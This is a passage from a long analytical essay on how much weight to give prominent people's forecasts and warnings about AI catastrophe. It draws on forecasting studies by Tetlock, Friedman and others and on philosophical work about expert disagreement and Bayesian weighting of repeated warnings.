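Short-run accuracy did not solve this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into quarters by their accuracy on resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of long-run risk. The most accurate forecasters were no more or less worried than the least accurate, and none of the correlations between accuracy and estimated risk was statistically significant.

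This result doesn't prove that forecasting skill is useless for judging long-run risk. Only 38 questions had resolved, many of them about energy or weapons, and luck affects a score based on so few questions enough that it can hide a real connection. People also scored well on the near-term questions mostly by expecting little change, which may be a poor habit when judging whether something unprecedented will happen.

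The experts gave more probability than the superforecasters to the AI progress that followed, but that doesn't settle whether their 3% estimate of extinction risk is better than the superforecasters' 0.38%. Alexander breaks the extinction forecast into three steps: AI reaches human level, it turns against people, and it succeeds in killing them. A good record of predicting test scores is evidence mainly about the first step. The superforecasters' answer about AGI by 2070 suggests that most of the disagreement is about the other two, on which nobody has a forecasting record.

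Track records are even less useful for comparing public figures. Khan has no scored forecasts about AI. Gates's best-known one, about the biology exam, was too cautious, but he has given no estimate of extinction risk, and the exam forecast would be a poor reason to adjust one. A reader who wants a number for AI risk has to judge the arguments, average the estimates or work with the whole range.

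### The World Economic Forum's yearly survey

Each autumn the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting of business and political leaders, asks several hundred people from business, government, universities and charities which global risks worry them most. It publishes the answers in January in its *Global Risks Report*. The survey is only a rough measure of what leaders think, since some respondents are academics, but it records what respondents feared before they knew what would happen.

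| Report | Infectious disease | AI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | 2nd for impact | Not listed separately |
| January 2020 | 10th for impact, outside the top ten for likelihood | Not listed separately |
| January 2021 | 1st for impact, 4th for likelihood | Not listed separately |
| January 2023 | Outside the top ten | Not listed separately |
| January 2024 | Outside the top ten | 6th over ten years, 29th over two |
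| January 2026 | Outside the top ten | 5th over ten years, 30th over two |

Hendrycks was therefore only partly right about pandemics. Leaders were aware of the risk before COVID-19, but they ranked it higher after a scare and then lower again. Its high ranking in 2015 followed the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. In autumn 2019, shortly before doctors in Wuhan noticed the new coronavirus, respondents for the January 2020 report still ranked a pandemic among the ten most damaging risks but not among the ten most likely. That wasn't necessarily a mistake, because a disaster with a small chance of happening each year belongs low on a list of likely events. By 2023 infectious disease had dropped out of the top ten again, although one pandemic does little to prevent the next. The Forum has also changed its questions, so small shifts in ranking mean little.

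Before 2024 the survey grouped AI with other new technologies under a broader heading, which never reached the top ten. When the Forum asked specifically about emerging technologies for its 2017 report, respondents picked AI and robotics from a list of twelve as the one with the greatest potential for harm. AI became a leading long-term worry only in the first survey after ChatGPT and the extinction statement, so its rise in the ranking followed the public discussion. The Forum's category, "Adverse outcomes of AI", also covers far more than extinction, including lost jobs and failures in critical services.

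Bill Gates did better than the survey on pandemics. In a 2015 talk, he said that if anything killed more than ten million people in the next few decades, it was "most likely to be a highly infectious virus rather than a war". The World Health Organization later estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic had caused about 15 million deaths by the end of 2021. Gates had spent years funding vaccines and listening to epidemiologists, and was repeating a warning that many of them had given.

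## What the cases share, and what studies of prominent forecasters found

Prominent non-specialists have often been right that a technology would matter but wrong about when, how much or in what form. The table compares their errors with the record of specialists and, where available, with pooled forecasts.

| Case | Non-specialists' error | What they got wrong | Did specialists or pooled forecasters do better? |
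|---|---|---|---|
| America in 1980, as forecast in 1955 | Too hopeful | Free energy, atomic transport, an end to recessions | Not on energy, where von Neumann was also wrong |
| Futurists and novelists | Mostly too early | Dates and details | Unknown, as nobody scored specialists on the same questions |
| Automation, 1964 | Too alarmed | Loss of jobs | A mixed commission did, but AI researchers were decades too early about the machines |
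| The internet, 1990s | Mostly too doubtful | Online shopping, growth, economic effects | Cerf did, but Metcalfe did not |
| Cures from the genome, 2000 | Too hopeful | How soon treatments would arrive | Slightly, though Collins was also too early |
| Dangers of biotechnology, 1976 and 2008 | Too alarmed | Scale of the harm | Most specialists did |
| Year 2000 bug | Too alarmed | Recession and blackouts | Software specialists were divided, but a survey of economists did much better |
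| AI progress | Both too early and too doubtful | Driverless cars, the limits of language models | Specialists and superforecasters also expected too little on most tests |
| Catastrophe from AI | Unknown | Nothing has settled it | Unknown |

### Where the cases disagree

Non-specialists expected too much from atomic energy and the genome, but too little from the internet and language models. They overestimated danger more consistently. The mass unemployment, runaway microbes, crop disaster and Y2K recession they predicted did not happen. But Bill Gates's 2015 warning about a pandemic came true, and Martin Rees's warning about a laboratory accident may have.

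Specialists did better when the question was about something they studied. Biologists had this advantage when forecasting the effects of gene splicing, but programmers did not have it when forecasting whether date errors would cause a recession.

Pooled forecasts exist for only two of the settled cases. The economists surveyed around the year 2000 and the superforecasters of 2022 both expected things to go on much as before, which was accurate for the economy but not for AI.

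The choice of cases could explain much of this pattern. Computers, the internet, gene splicing and AI all turned out to work, so people who doubted them look foolish. People who doubted home atomic generators or personal helicopters in 1955 were right, but few people collect their quotations. The choice of warnings matters too. Y2K is famous because so little happened, but early warnings about asbestos and leaded petrol proved right, and including them would make alarm look wiser.

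### Tetlock's 284 experts

A fairer test chooses the forecasters and the questions before anyone knows the answers. Philip Tetlock began one in the mid-1980s and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He recruited 284 people whose work involved forecasting, including economists, political scientists, journalists and intelligence analysts, and kept their names secret.

Each question in *Expert Political Judgment* offered three outcomes, for example that a country's growth would be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. The expert divided ten points among the three to show how likely each was. The experts made about 28,000 forecasts, or more than 82,000 separate probabilities.

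*Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing. A rule that always predicted more of the same did slightly better than the average expert, and formal statistical models did best. Events that the experts called 90% likely happened about 70% of the time, Tetlock said in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*. Optimists gave good outcomes a 65% chance, but 15% of them happened, and pessimists gave bad outcomes a 70% chance, but 12% happened, according to Reason's *Study Finds Liberal Pundits More Accurate Than Conservatives*.

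In his column *The problem with punditry*, Tetlock concluded that his results favoured sceptics who suspect that famous experts make worse forecasts. CXO Advisory's summary of Tetlock's book reports that experts' overconfidence rose with their media prominence. Menand, in *Everybody's an Expert*, quotes Tetlock's finding that "experts in demand" were more overconfident than colleagues who worked "far from the limelight". This is a correlation, so fame may make people overconfident, or producers may prefer guests who already are.

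The best predictor of accuracy was how people thought. Tetlock borrowed two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" applied one big idea to many subjects and often called things certain or impossible. "Foxes" drew on many sources, doubted themselves and said "however" more often than "moreover". Foxes beat random guessing and sometimes the mechanical rule, while hedgehogs lost to both.

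Foxes also learned more from their mistakes. Tetlock asked experts in advance how likely an event was if their own view of the world was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. He used their answers to calculate how much they should change their minds afterwards. Collins reports that foxes made 59% of the required change and hedgehogs 19%.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an expert is 80% sure of a theory. She thinks a certain reform has a 70% chance of happening if the theory is right and 30% if it is wrong. If the reform doesn't happen, her confidence should fall to about 63%. A typical fox would end up at about 70% and a typical hedgehog at about 77%.

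These findings don't show that expertise is worthless. Michael Gove, who campaigned for Britain to leave the European Union, cited the book as a reason to doubt the experts who opposed leaving. Tetlock called that a "somewhat dangerous misreading" in 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*. The only laypeople Tetlock tested against the experts were Berkeley psychology students, who did far worse than both the experts and random guessing, according to Bet On It's *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*.

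### Pundits on television and in print

Tetlock's participants answered his questions anonymously, which may be different from speaking on television. *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?* (Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues, 2011), a paper by five Hamilton College students, scored what named people had said in public. The students listed widely read columnists and frequent guests on three Sunday talk shows, then picked 26 at random. They collected 472 predictions from September 2007 to December 2008, a period that included a US presidential election. Two students coded each person separately and then agreed on a list.

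They scored each person as follows:

Score = 10 × (right − wrong) / total predictions

Hedged predictions counted toward the total number of predictions but scored zero. The economist Paul Krugman had the highest score, 8.2, with 15 predictions right, one wrong and one hedged. The columnist Cal Thomas had the lowest, −8.7, with one right and 14 wrong.

Six of the 26 forecasters did significantly better than a coin flip, four did significantly worse, and the other 16 had made too few predictions to tell. Hamilton College's *Welcome to beat the press* reports that nine beat a coin flip, which matches the number who scored above five, but three of those nine could plausibly have been lucky.

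Beating a coin flip is also a weak test, because many of the predictions were easy. Three of the six successful forecasters were Democratic politicians (Ed Rendell, Chuck Schumer and Nancy Pelosi) who predicted Democratic success in a year when Democrats won. Senator Lindsey Graham, a friend and adviser of the Republican candidate John McCain, got 27 of 41 predictions wrong. He was still forecasting a McCain victory two days before the vote, despite clear polls to the contrary. In a year when Republicans won, the same loyalties would have produced nearly the opposite ranking.

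The students found that liberals were more accurate than conservatives, but warned against applying this to other periods. They also found that people with law degrees were less accurate, and that age, sex and years in journalism made no significant difference. Politicians used more extreme language than others but were not significantly more or less accurate.

Krugman's result shows that one good period proves little about a forecaster. Most of his 2007–08 predictions were about housing, unemployment and the economic crisis, which fall within his own subject. Most of the forecasts he had made ten years earlier in his *Red Herring* column failed, including two about the economy.

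### Finance chiefs and the stock market

Company leaders rarely give probabilities in public, but they have given them in private surveys. From 2001 to 2011, researchers at Duke University asked finance executives every quarter what return they expected from the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, over the next year. Each executive also gave a low figure that the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below and a high figure that it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. The return should therefore have fallen between the two figures 80% of the time.

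*Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) found that the actual return fell within executives' forecast ranges 36.3% of the time across 13,346 forecasts, and only 59% of the time even in the calmest quarters. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, while the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of actual yearly returns was 42.2 points. Only 3.4% of the executives gave a range that wide.

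Executives who were overconfident about the market were also overconfident about their own firms' projects. Their firms tended to invest and borrow more, though the researchers could not show that overconfidence was the cause. Only 5–8% of the people contacted replied to a typical survey, so the exact figures may not hold for all finance chiefs. But another team found a similar pattern among Japanese chief executives.

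*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up with 14,800 forecasts, found that the executives' ranges were too narrow, though on average their forecasts were neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic. Executives widened their ranges after a miss, but not enough.

### National security officials

The largest study of officials avoided low response rates. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman (2025) surveyed students at four military colleges in the United States, Canada, Norway and Italy as part of their courses. In most of the 19 groups, more than 90% of students took part. Officers who reach the rank of colonel usually need a degree from such a college, so the sample is close to a cross-section of people on their way to senior jobs.

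Between 2015 and 2023, officials from more than 40 NATO members and partner countries made 63,130 judgements. About three-quarters of the 1,894 officials were serving military officers, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. Each official estimated how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true. Most statements were about the present, such as whether NATO's members spent more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

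When officials said a statement had a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. Statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. In groups that used words instead of numbers, statements called "almost certain" were true only 68% of the time.

The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have received by answering 50% every time, and 68% of them scored worse than 0.25. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, so they had some knowledge, but their overconfidence hurt their scores more than this knowledge helped. Claims made with 90% confidence that are true 57% of the time score 0.354 on average, while the same claims made with 57% confidence score 0.245. Friedman calculated that 96% of the officials would have improved their scores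 by being less certain about every answer.

The officials also tended to give too high a probability to whichever statement they were asked about. Friedman asked some officials how likely it was that the extremist group ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and asked others the reverse. The two averages should add up to about 100%, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110%. Public figures may likewise overestimate the likelihood of a particular disaster when they aren't asked about the alternatives.

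Friedman then tested a brief training exercise. He randomly assigned 689 officials to read about a page, with a graph, on how overconfident earlier groups had been, while 643 others went straight to the questions. The readers spent an average of two minutes on it. They scored 0.274 and the others 0.291 (lower is better), a difference far too large to be chance. About nine-tenths of the improvement came from greater caution. But the trained officials still did worse than someone answering 50% every time, and each official took only one survey, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts.

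The answers were also given quickly, in a classroom. David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts from the Middle East division of Canada's intelligence secretariat and found that the analysts were too cautious. Careful written analysis may therefore correct some of the overconfidence, though Friedman points out that leaders often decide under time pressure and start from their first impressions.

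### Why prominent people are overconfident

People who aren't prominent are overconfident too. Friedman gave one of his surveys to 775 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and they were about as overconfident as the officials. According to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials*, he has found similar results among students and financial professionals. The question is why rank and experience don't remove a bias that most people have, and why fame seems to make it worse.

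Part of the answer is that audiences reward confidence. Tetlock described a television producer who picks a guest confidently predicting a coup in Saudi Arabia over one explaining why little will probably change. *Ditch the 'Experts'* (Colvin, 2006) quotes his description of experts, the media and the public as locked in a "symbiotic triangle". Replying to Gardner and Tetlock, the economist Robin Hanson argued that audiences mostly want clever commentary and a connection with impressive people. He had heard that a large media company in Washington dropped a plan to collect pundits' records, supposedly because readers weren't interested. The Y2K case fits this explanation, since Edward Yardeni became famous for predicting a recession, while few people could name any of the 51 economists in the *Wall Street Journal* survey who didn't.

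Hedgehogs also benefit from how people remember predictions. Tetlock told WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* that hedgehogs would be overrepresented on a list of the most far-sighted predictions of the previous 50 years, although their average record is worse.

Relying on one big idea explains some errors in the technology cases, including Ray Kurzweil's forecasts of life expectancy. But John Cochrane, a finance professor, defended hedgehogs in another reply to Gardner and Tetlock. He accepted that they are bad at predicting events, but argued that they can be better at predicting a policy's effects because a few sound principles keep them from getting lost in detail. His example was the economist Milton Friedman, who used simple reasoning in 1968 to predict that continued inflation would not keep unemployment down.

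Herbert Simon's work on automation supports Cochrane. Simon used one economic principle to forecast well how people and machines would divide the work, though his date for machines that could do any job was wrong. The Triple Revolution committee also relied on one idea but got the 1960s wrong. A single idea can be useful if it is sound and the forecaster doesn't attach an overconfident date to it.

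Another cause is the lack of feedback. Gardner and Tetlock note that weather forecasters and professional bridge players, who find out quickly whether they were right, are among the best-calibrated people studied. Every group of officials in Friedman's study told him they had never received this kind of feedback. American intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted collecting data on their own accuracy, partly for fear of exposing analysts to too much criticism. Few pundits ask for such feedback either. *Book review expert political judgment* (2019) quotes Tetlock as writing that they would have to be "exceptionally honest or masochistic" to volunteer for scoring. He also expected that any fair rating system would soon have to compete with fake ones that favoured particular political camps.

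People with a stake in an outcome tend to predict the result they want, as Graham did with McCain and Elon Musk did with robotaxis. This bias explains the direction of some errors better than it explains excessive certainty. Finance chiefs surveyed about the stock market gave ranges that were too narrow, though they had nothing to gain from doing so.

Overconfidence may help people become prominent in business, whether or not their forecasts are good. Ben-David and colleagues cite a theory that overconfident managers take large risks and so either reach the top or lose their jobs, while more cautious ones stay in the middle. Hanson adds that firms often prefer managers who promise too much, because such managers push their teams harder.

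### What carries over to technology

Few of these studies are about technology. Tetlock asked about politics and economics, the Hamilton students mostly scored predictions about elections, and the finance chiefs forecast a stock index. Only 2,546 of the judgements in Friedman's study were forecasts. The officials were even more overconfident in their forecasts than in their judgements about present facts, but the forecasts may have been harder.

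Overconfidence probably carries over. It appeared among officials, executives and pundits, and also among the readers who gave Nicholas Carlini their forecast ranges for AI in 2027 and 2030. The size of the error is much less certain, because it depends on which questions are asked. Bryan Caplan's complaint that Tetlock left out easy questions also applies to Friedman's survey. Friedman advises officials to treat a claim that feels 90% likely as closer to 60%. Applying that correction to every claim about technology would be a mistake, since some are nearly certain, such as the 1955 forecast that medicine would conquer polio.

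Tetlock's finding that specialists barely beat well-informed readers is a weaker guide to forecasts of technology. Gardner and Tetlock thought that knowledge stopped adding much to political forecasts at about the level of an attentive reader of *The Economist*. But in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) checked forecasts from 1988 and 1997 over periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock and his co-authors called the nuclear result a surprise. Of these findings, it is the closest to technology forecasting, since building a bomb depends partly on engineering. The AI specialists of 2022 also beat the superforecasters at forecasting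 results on AI tests, though not at forecasting green technology.

The advice to expect little change applies least well to transformative technologies. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that people expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term. Collins's predicted dates for genetic medicine fit that pattern, but most forecasters of AI test scores since 2022 have expected too little change even a year or two ahead.

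## How much weight to give elite opinions on AI risk

Prominent people tend to be overconfident forecasters, but ministers and company boards still have to respond when such a person warns that AI could kill millions of people, or insists that it won't. Checking the speaker's record isn't enough, because accuracy on short-run questions had no measurable link to people's estimates of long-run risk. Philosophers and forecasters have proposed several other ways to decide how much to trust the speaker.

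### Starting from what trusted people believe

In *Common sense as a prior* (2013), the philosopher Nick Beckstead advised readers to believe what "a broad coalition of trustworthy people" would believe if they had the reader's evidence and were trying to be accurate. He called this group's way of thinking elite common sense. The "prior" in the title is the opinion someone starts with before considering new evidence.

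Beckstead would choose the elite group by signs that most people accept, such as academic or business success. He argued that choosing the people who impress you most is risky because they probably share your blind spots. As a rough guide, he suggested the top 10% of people with an Ivy League-level education. That group would defer to doctors about medicine and physicists about physics, so following it often means following specialists.

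He accepted that elite common sense is often wrong, but claimed that most individuals who depart from it are wrong more often. Similarly, markets often misprice shares, but that doesn't help an investor who can't tell which shares are mispriced.

He also gave people's conclusions more weight than their stated reasons. Villagers in Java treated children's night blindness by dropping juice from a roasted lamb's liver into their eyes, then fed them the rest of the liver. Eating the liver helped because it is rich in vitamin A, though nobody thought of it as part of the treatment. By the same argument, Stephen Fry's weak reasoning about superintelligence doesn't show that he is wrong to worry. But a remedy that works tends to spread because people recover, whereas nobody has had a comparable chance to learn which beliefs about AI catastrophe are right.

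Beckstead thought people try hardest to be accurate when they would soon suffer for a mistake. He expected less of them when the consequences are far off, and even less when they are unwilling to consider arguments carefully. Both conditions are common in public debate about AI catastrophe.

A commenter, Wei Dai, raised the best objection. Several film studios chose Blu-ray discs partly because of a copy-protection system that one analyst expected to last ten years. Dai said somebody broke it within a month of the first protected discs. Dai believed that most cryptographers privately thought such systems were hopeless. The executives probably heard only from the consultants who sold them the system and from others who couldn't break it themselves and were embarrassed to say that somebody else might.

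Dai suggested asking, "If this were a bad system, would these people have told me?" Beckstead replied that the executives had lacked access to the specialists' opinion, and he accepted that his method could have given them the wrong answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky also commented that he was more comfortable treating elite opinion as "a point of departure" than as a final verdict. Yudkowsky's approach is sensible for AI risk, where a company's staff may know things that they have reasons not to say in public.

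### Underrating what will become possible

Muehlhauser wrote in *Futurism's Track Record* (2014) that elite common sense "massively underestimates" what will become technically possible. He thought futurists predicted this much better, as long as they respected known physics. But he also thought they expected inventions too soon and, like everyone else, were bad at predicting social effects and which products would sell.

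Muehlhauser treats a steady shift in elite opinion as a clue to the truth on questions that nobody has settled yet. One of his examples is human-level AI. Few prominent intellectuals apart from pioneers such as John von Neumann thought it possible in 1955, and more came to accept the possibility as computing advanced. Such a shift is only a clue, since opinion can also follow fashion.

He described all this as his impression from reading many old predictions, not as the result of a survey. One commenter pointed out that unless researchers choose their cases systematically, they may end up with the people who were right or spectacularly wrong. Another gave the example of airships, which flew as predicted but which forecasters also expected to capture cities and sink navies.

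In the 1955 *Fortune* essays, prominent people expected far too much of atomic energy, which is a counterexample to the word "massively". Luu's low grades for futurists are weaker evidence against Muehlhauser. Luu counted a forecast that came true a few years late as a failure, and Muehlhauser had already conceded that futurists get dates wrong.

Recent results in mathematics support Muehlhauser's argument. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem soon after the head of the institute that offers the prizes had called that prospect distant. A famous person's claim that AI will never be able to do something therefore deserves little weight. But a catastrophe also depends on whether a very capable AI would turn against people and whether they could stop it. Muehlhauser's argument has no bearing on those questions, so it isn't a reason to believe every warning.

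### Judging outside one's field

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2019) warned in *Epistemic Trespassing* against experts passing judgement outside their field. His first example is Linus Pauling, the chemist who signed the Triple Revolution memorandum and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer.

Ballantyne argues that people who know they lack another field's evidence or skills should become less confident, unless they have one of three defences:

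- The other field has no evidence that matters to the question.
- Their own field's evidence settles it.
- Their skills carry over.

He thinks these defences rarely work. People seldom know enough about another field to dismiss it, and if their own evidence were conclusive, the debate would probably have ended.

He tests the third defence against research on learning. Children in Brazil could do the arithmetic they needed to sell food in the street but failed at similar sums on paper in a classroom. In another study, researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. About three-quarters gave a number. One child who answered 36 explained that you add in problems like this. A successful chief executive who treats AI safety as an ordinary product-safety problem may be making the same kind of mistake.

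The main difficulty in applying Ballantyne's warning to AI is deciding whose field it is. The blogger Noah Smith asked who gets to define the boundaries of expertise in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* Ballantyne uses the term "hybridized" for questions that need evidence or skills from several fields, such as what killed the dinosaurs. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is such a question, because it depends on machine learning, computer security, military strategy, economics and how governments behave in a crisis. An AI researcher who gives a confident probability of extinction is therefore trespassing too, though less far outside their expertise than an actor would be.

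Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think outsiders can justify their opinions more often than most philosophers have recognised, but only if they have a good sense of how to defer and to whom. Ballantyne similarly suspects that answering most important questions requires some trespassing into other fields, and he suggests that people should "never trespass alone" but work with someone from the other field who can test their answers.

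Ballantyne also accepts investigating a question and objects only to holding a confident opinion about it. By that standard, the Cambridge citizens' board behaved well over gene splicing and Mayor Vellucci did not.

### Choosing between experts who disagree

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson can decide which of two specialists to trust without becoming a specialist. He proposed using five kinds of evidence, which the table applies to AI catastrophe.

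| Evidence | What a layperson can check | How well it works for AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Whether one side answers objections that the other cannot | Fairly well, since people on both sides have written in plain language |
| Agreement | How many other specialists take the same side | Poorly, because estimates vary widely and many people share sources |
| Credentials | Qualifications and other experts' assessments | They show knowledge of AI, which is only part of the question |
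| Interests | Who gains if people believe the claim | Well for company heads, less well for whole professions |
| Track record | Whether earlier answers proved right | Only for related questions, such as AI test results |

Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of expertise. A layperson can't calculate whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer who keeps getting such dates right must know something that others don't. This test works because eclipses happen often and the public can watch them. Predictions of AI catastrophe can't be checked repeatedly in this way.

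To illustrate how interests can affect conclusions, Goldman cited a 1999 study of research on cancer drugs. It found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The researchers need not have lied, since funding can influence which questions people ask and how they describe the answers.

The best objection to Goldman is that laypeople need some expertise to use his tests. Goldman acknowledged that they may mistake a polished debater for a well-informed one, and that a juror can't leave the courtroom to look up an expert witness's record. A minister can have staff look up an expert's record, so the objection has less force in government than in court.

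In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argues that under uncertainty, experts are not significantly more likely than novices to be right and are prone to much the same biases. That is too sweeping for technology, where specialists did better than non-specialists on the dangers of gene splicing and on which countries would build nuclear weapons. But his warning is fair for estimates of extinction risk, since AI researchers' own estimates shifted with the wording of the question.

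### One warning or ten

Goldman also showed when a second opinion adds nothing to the first. Call the first speaker X and the second Y. The factor by which both warnings together should change the odds of danger is

[P(X warns, if danger) / P(X warns, if no danger)] × [P(Y warns, if X warns and danger) / P(Y warns, if X warns and no danger)]

Here P means "the probability that". If Y always repeats X, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, so the bracket equals 1 and Y's warning adds no evidence to X's. If Y repeats 80% of X's warnings whether or not they are true, both probabilities are 0.8 and the bracket still equals 1.

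Suppose a board puts the risk of catastrophe at 5%, and a certain kind of public figure is 1.5 times as likely to warn of the danger if it is real as if it isn't. A 5% risk means odds of 5 to 95. One warning multiplies those odds by 1.5, making them 7.5 to 95, or a risk of about 7.3%. Each further independent warning from such a figure multiplies the odds by 1.5 again.

| What the board hears | Odds multiplied by | Risk |
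|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 5% |
| One warning | 1.5 | 7.3% |
| Ten independent warnings | 57.7 | 75% |
| One warning, then nine that are mostly copied (1.1 each) | 3.5 | 16% |
| Ten warnings that repeat one source | 1.5 | 7.3% |
| One dismissal | 1 / 1.5 | 3.4% |
| Ten independent dismissals | 1 / 57.7 | 0.09% |
| Ten dismissals that repeat one source | 1 / 1.5 | 3.4% |

The rows for dismissals assume that a public figure is 1.5 times as likely to dismiss the danger when it isn't real as when it is real. A warning and a dismissal of equal strength then cancel out, and the risk returns to 5%.

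The figure of 1.5 is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If each warning were 1.1 times as likely when the danger is real, ten independent warnings would raise the estimated risk to 12%, not 75%. Whether the speakers are independent matters even more. Ursula von der Leyen and Mark Beall both relied on AI specialists, so their warnings would add little to the specialists' own. Dismissals can share a source too. Donald Trump and David Sacks made much the same argument, so their two dismissals probably count for little more than one.

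A board can also count the same opinion twice if its starting estimate already reflects it. If its 5% came from a survey of AI researchers, a politician who repeats those researchers' views adds no new evidence, and the estimate should stay at 5% instead of rising to 7.3%.

How newspapers choose whom to quote also matters. Suppose 1,000 famous people might speak about AI, and 3% of them would warn of danger if it were real and 2% if it weren't. About 30 people would give warnings in the first case and 20 in the second, so a newspaper could find ten to quote either way. The board would learn almost nothing from the ten quotations unless it also knew how many people had kept quiet or disagreed.

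A speaker's interests affect how much their opinion should change our estimate of the risk. For example, a chief executive might publicly dismiss the danger 95% of the time if it weren't real and 90% of the time if it were, and otherwise warn about it. A dismissal would then lower a 5% estimate only to 4.7%, because the executive would probably dismiss the danger either way. A warning would be twice as likely if the danger were real, so it would raise the estimate to 9.5%. The same reasoning supports Ralph Nader's advice to give extra weight to statements that harm the speaker, but it applies only if the warning really does harm the speaker. An executive who expects warnings to attract investors or to bring rules that hurt smaller rivals might give them whether or not the danger is real.

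Warnings from a small minority need separate treatment. The economist Robin Hanson, quoted in *Is my view contrarian?*, argued that unusual views are less accurate on average than standard ones. He thought people who hold them should accept that outsiders will doubt them and offer outside evidence that people like them tend to be right. He added that an unlikely view may still deserve investigation.

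### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked on nuclear safety, developed a way to measure whose judgement deserves weight instead of guessing. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, explain how it works:

1. Analysts write two sets of questions. They want the answers to the target questions. For the test questions, they already know the answers or will soon, but the experts don't.
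2. For each question, every expert gives a middle estimate, a low figure with a 5% chance that the truth lies below it, and a high figure with a 5% chance that the truth lies above it.
3. The analysts check how often the true answers fall where the expert said they would. With ten test questions, about one answer should fall outside the range. An accurate expert would have three or more outside only 7% of the time, and five or more only 0.2% of the time.
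4. They multiply this accuracy score by a score for how narrow the ranges are. Accuracy scores vary far more than the scores for narrowness, so an expert can't make up for bad misses by sounding precise.
5. Experts whose accuracy is below a cutoff get no weight. The analysts combine the others' answers in proportion to their scores.

One study used the method to estimate how much invasive species brought in by ships had cost the Great Lakes. Nine experts answered 13 test questions, partly about fishing and wildlife watching, and only two of them received any weight. An equal mixture of all nine scored 0.044 out of 1 for accuracy, while the weighted mixture scored 0.928. The two mixtures gave similar middle estimates of the damage, but the equal mixture's ranges were 34% wider on average.

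Across 33 studies, only 87 of about 320 experts passed the usual statistical test for accuracy. Experts' ratings of each other did not identify the accurate ones, because the ratings followed experience and publications rather than performance. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) reported that weighting experts by performance improved predictions by 43%, compared with 29% for weighting them equally. So a board that can't test its advisers still gains a good deal by averaging their predictions.

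Weighting opinions by people's performance on test questions is hard to do for AI catastrophe. The questions must be closely related to the target, and readers must accept that doing well on them shows skill at predicting it. To judge predictions of how toxic a new chemical is to people, analysts can ask about its effects on other animals, but nobody has an equivalent for human extinction. Colson and Cooke also point out that expertise at prediction may not exist where the outcome depends heavily on people's behaviour, as it would if an AI went wrong and governments had to respond. Famous people would also have to agree to be tested, and few of the pundits Tetlock's team invited did.

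A government could still use the method for narrower questions. It might ask advisers how many serious security incidents involving AI agents will occur next year, or how many hours a company would need to shut down a misbehaving system. Good answers would show which advisers know the limits of their knowledge about current systems, but not who is right about extinction.

### What famous people's opinions are good evidence for

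Famous people are much better guides to what institutions will do than to how dangerous AI is. Al Gore, for example, accurately forecast that the internet would become a private business. Many famous people make the decisions or talk to the people who do, and they would soon face consequences for a mistake. Beckstead expected people to judge best under these conditions.

| Question | Weight for a famous person's opinion | What else to check |
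|---|---|---|
| What will a government do about AI? | High, if the speaker helps decide | Laws, budgets and earlier changes of mind |
| What will a company do? | High for the speaker's own company, less for its deadlines | Spending and contracts |
| What will the public accept? | Moderate | Opinion polls |
| What will AI be able to do? | Low, especially for "never" | Recent results and specialists' forecasts |
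| When will it happen? | Low | Pooled forecasts and the current trend |
| How likely is a catastrophe? | Low, unless the speaker has new information | The range of estimates and the arguments behind them |

Even on policy, actions are better evidence than words, as Trump's shifting language about AI and Philip Hammond's promise of driverless cars both showed.

A minister drafting a ban on superintelligence would want to know that people from both American parties signed the 2025 statement, but their signatures are almost no evidence about whether superintelligence would kill anyone.

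The main exception is when the speaker has information the public lacks. If a head of government has seen secret test results, a warning from them may be the only public sign of those results. Bill Gates's surprise in 2022 at how soon OpenAI's model passed a biology exam was useful to people who hadn't seen the model. The same reaction from an unknown engineer who had seen the demonstration would have been just as useful.

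Sometimes the exact probability doesn't matter. Suppose a board could spend $1 million to halve the chance of a $1 billion loss. This would save an average of $2 million if the risk were 0.4% and $25 million if it were 5%, so it is worthwhile on either estimate. If the precaution cost $10 million, it would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 2%, and the board would have good reason to examine the estimates more closely.

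### A procedure for warnings and reassurances

A minister or board could take these steps when a famous person makes news by talking about AI risk:

1. Write down the current estimate of the risk, as a range, and where it came from.
2. Find the speaker's exact words. Note the event, probability, date and mechanism, and mark any that are missing. A statement without them can show what the speaker wants but shouldn't change the estimate much.
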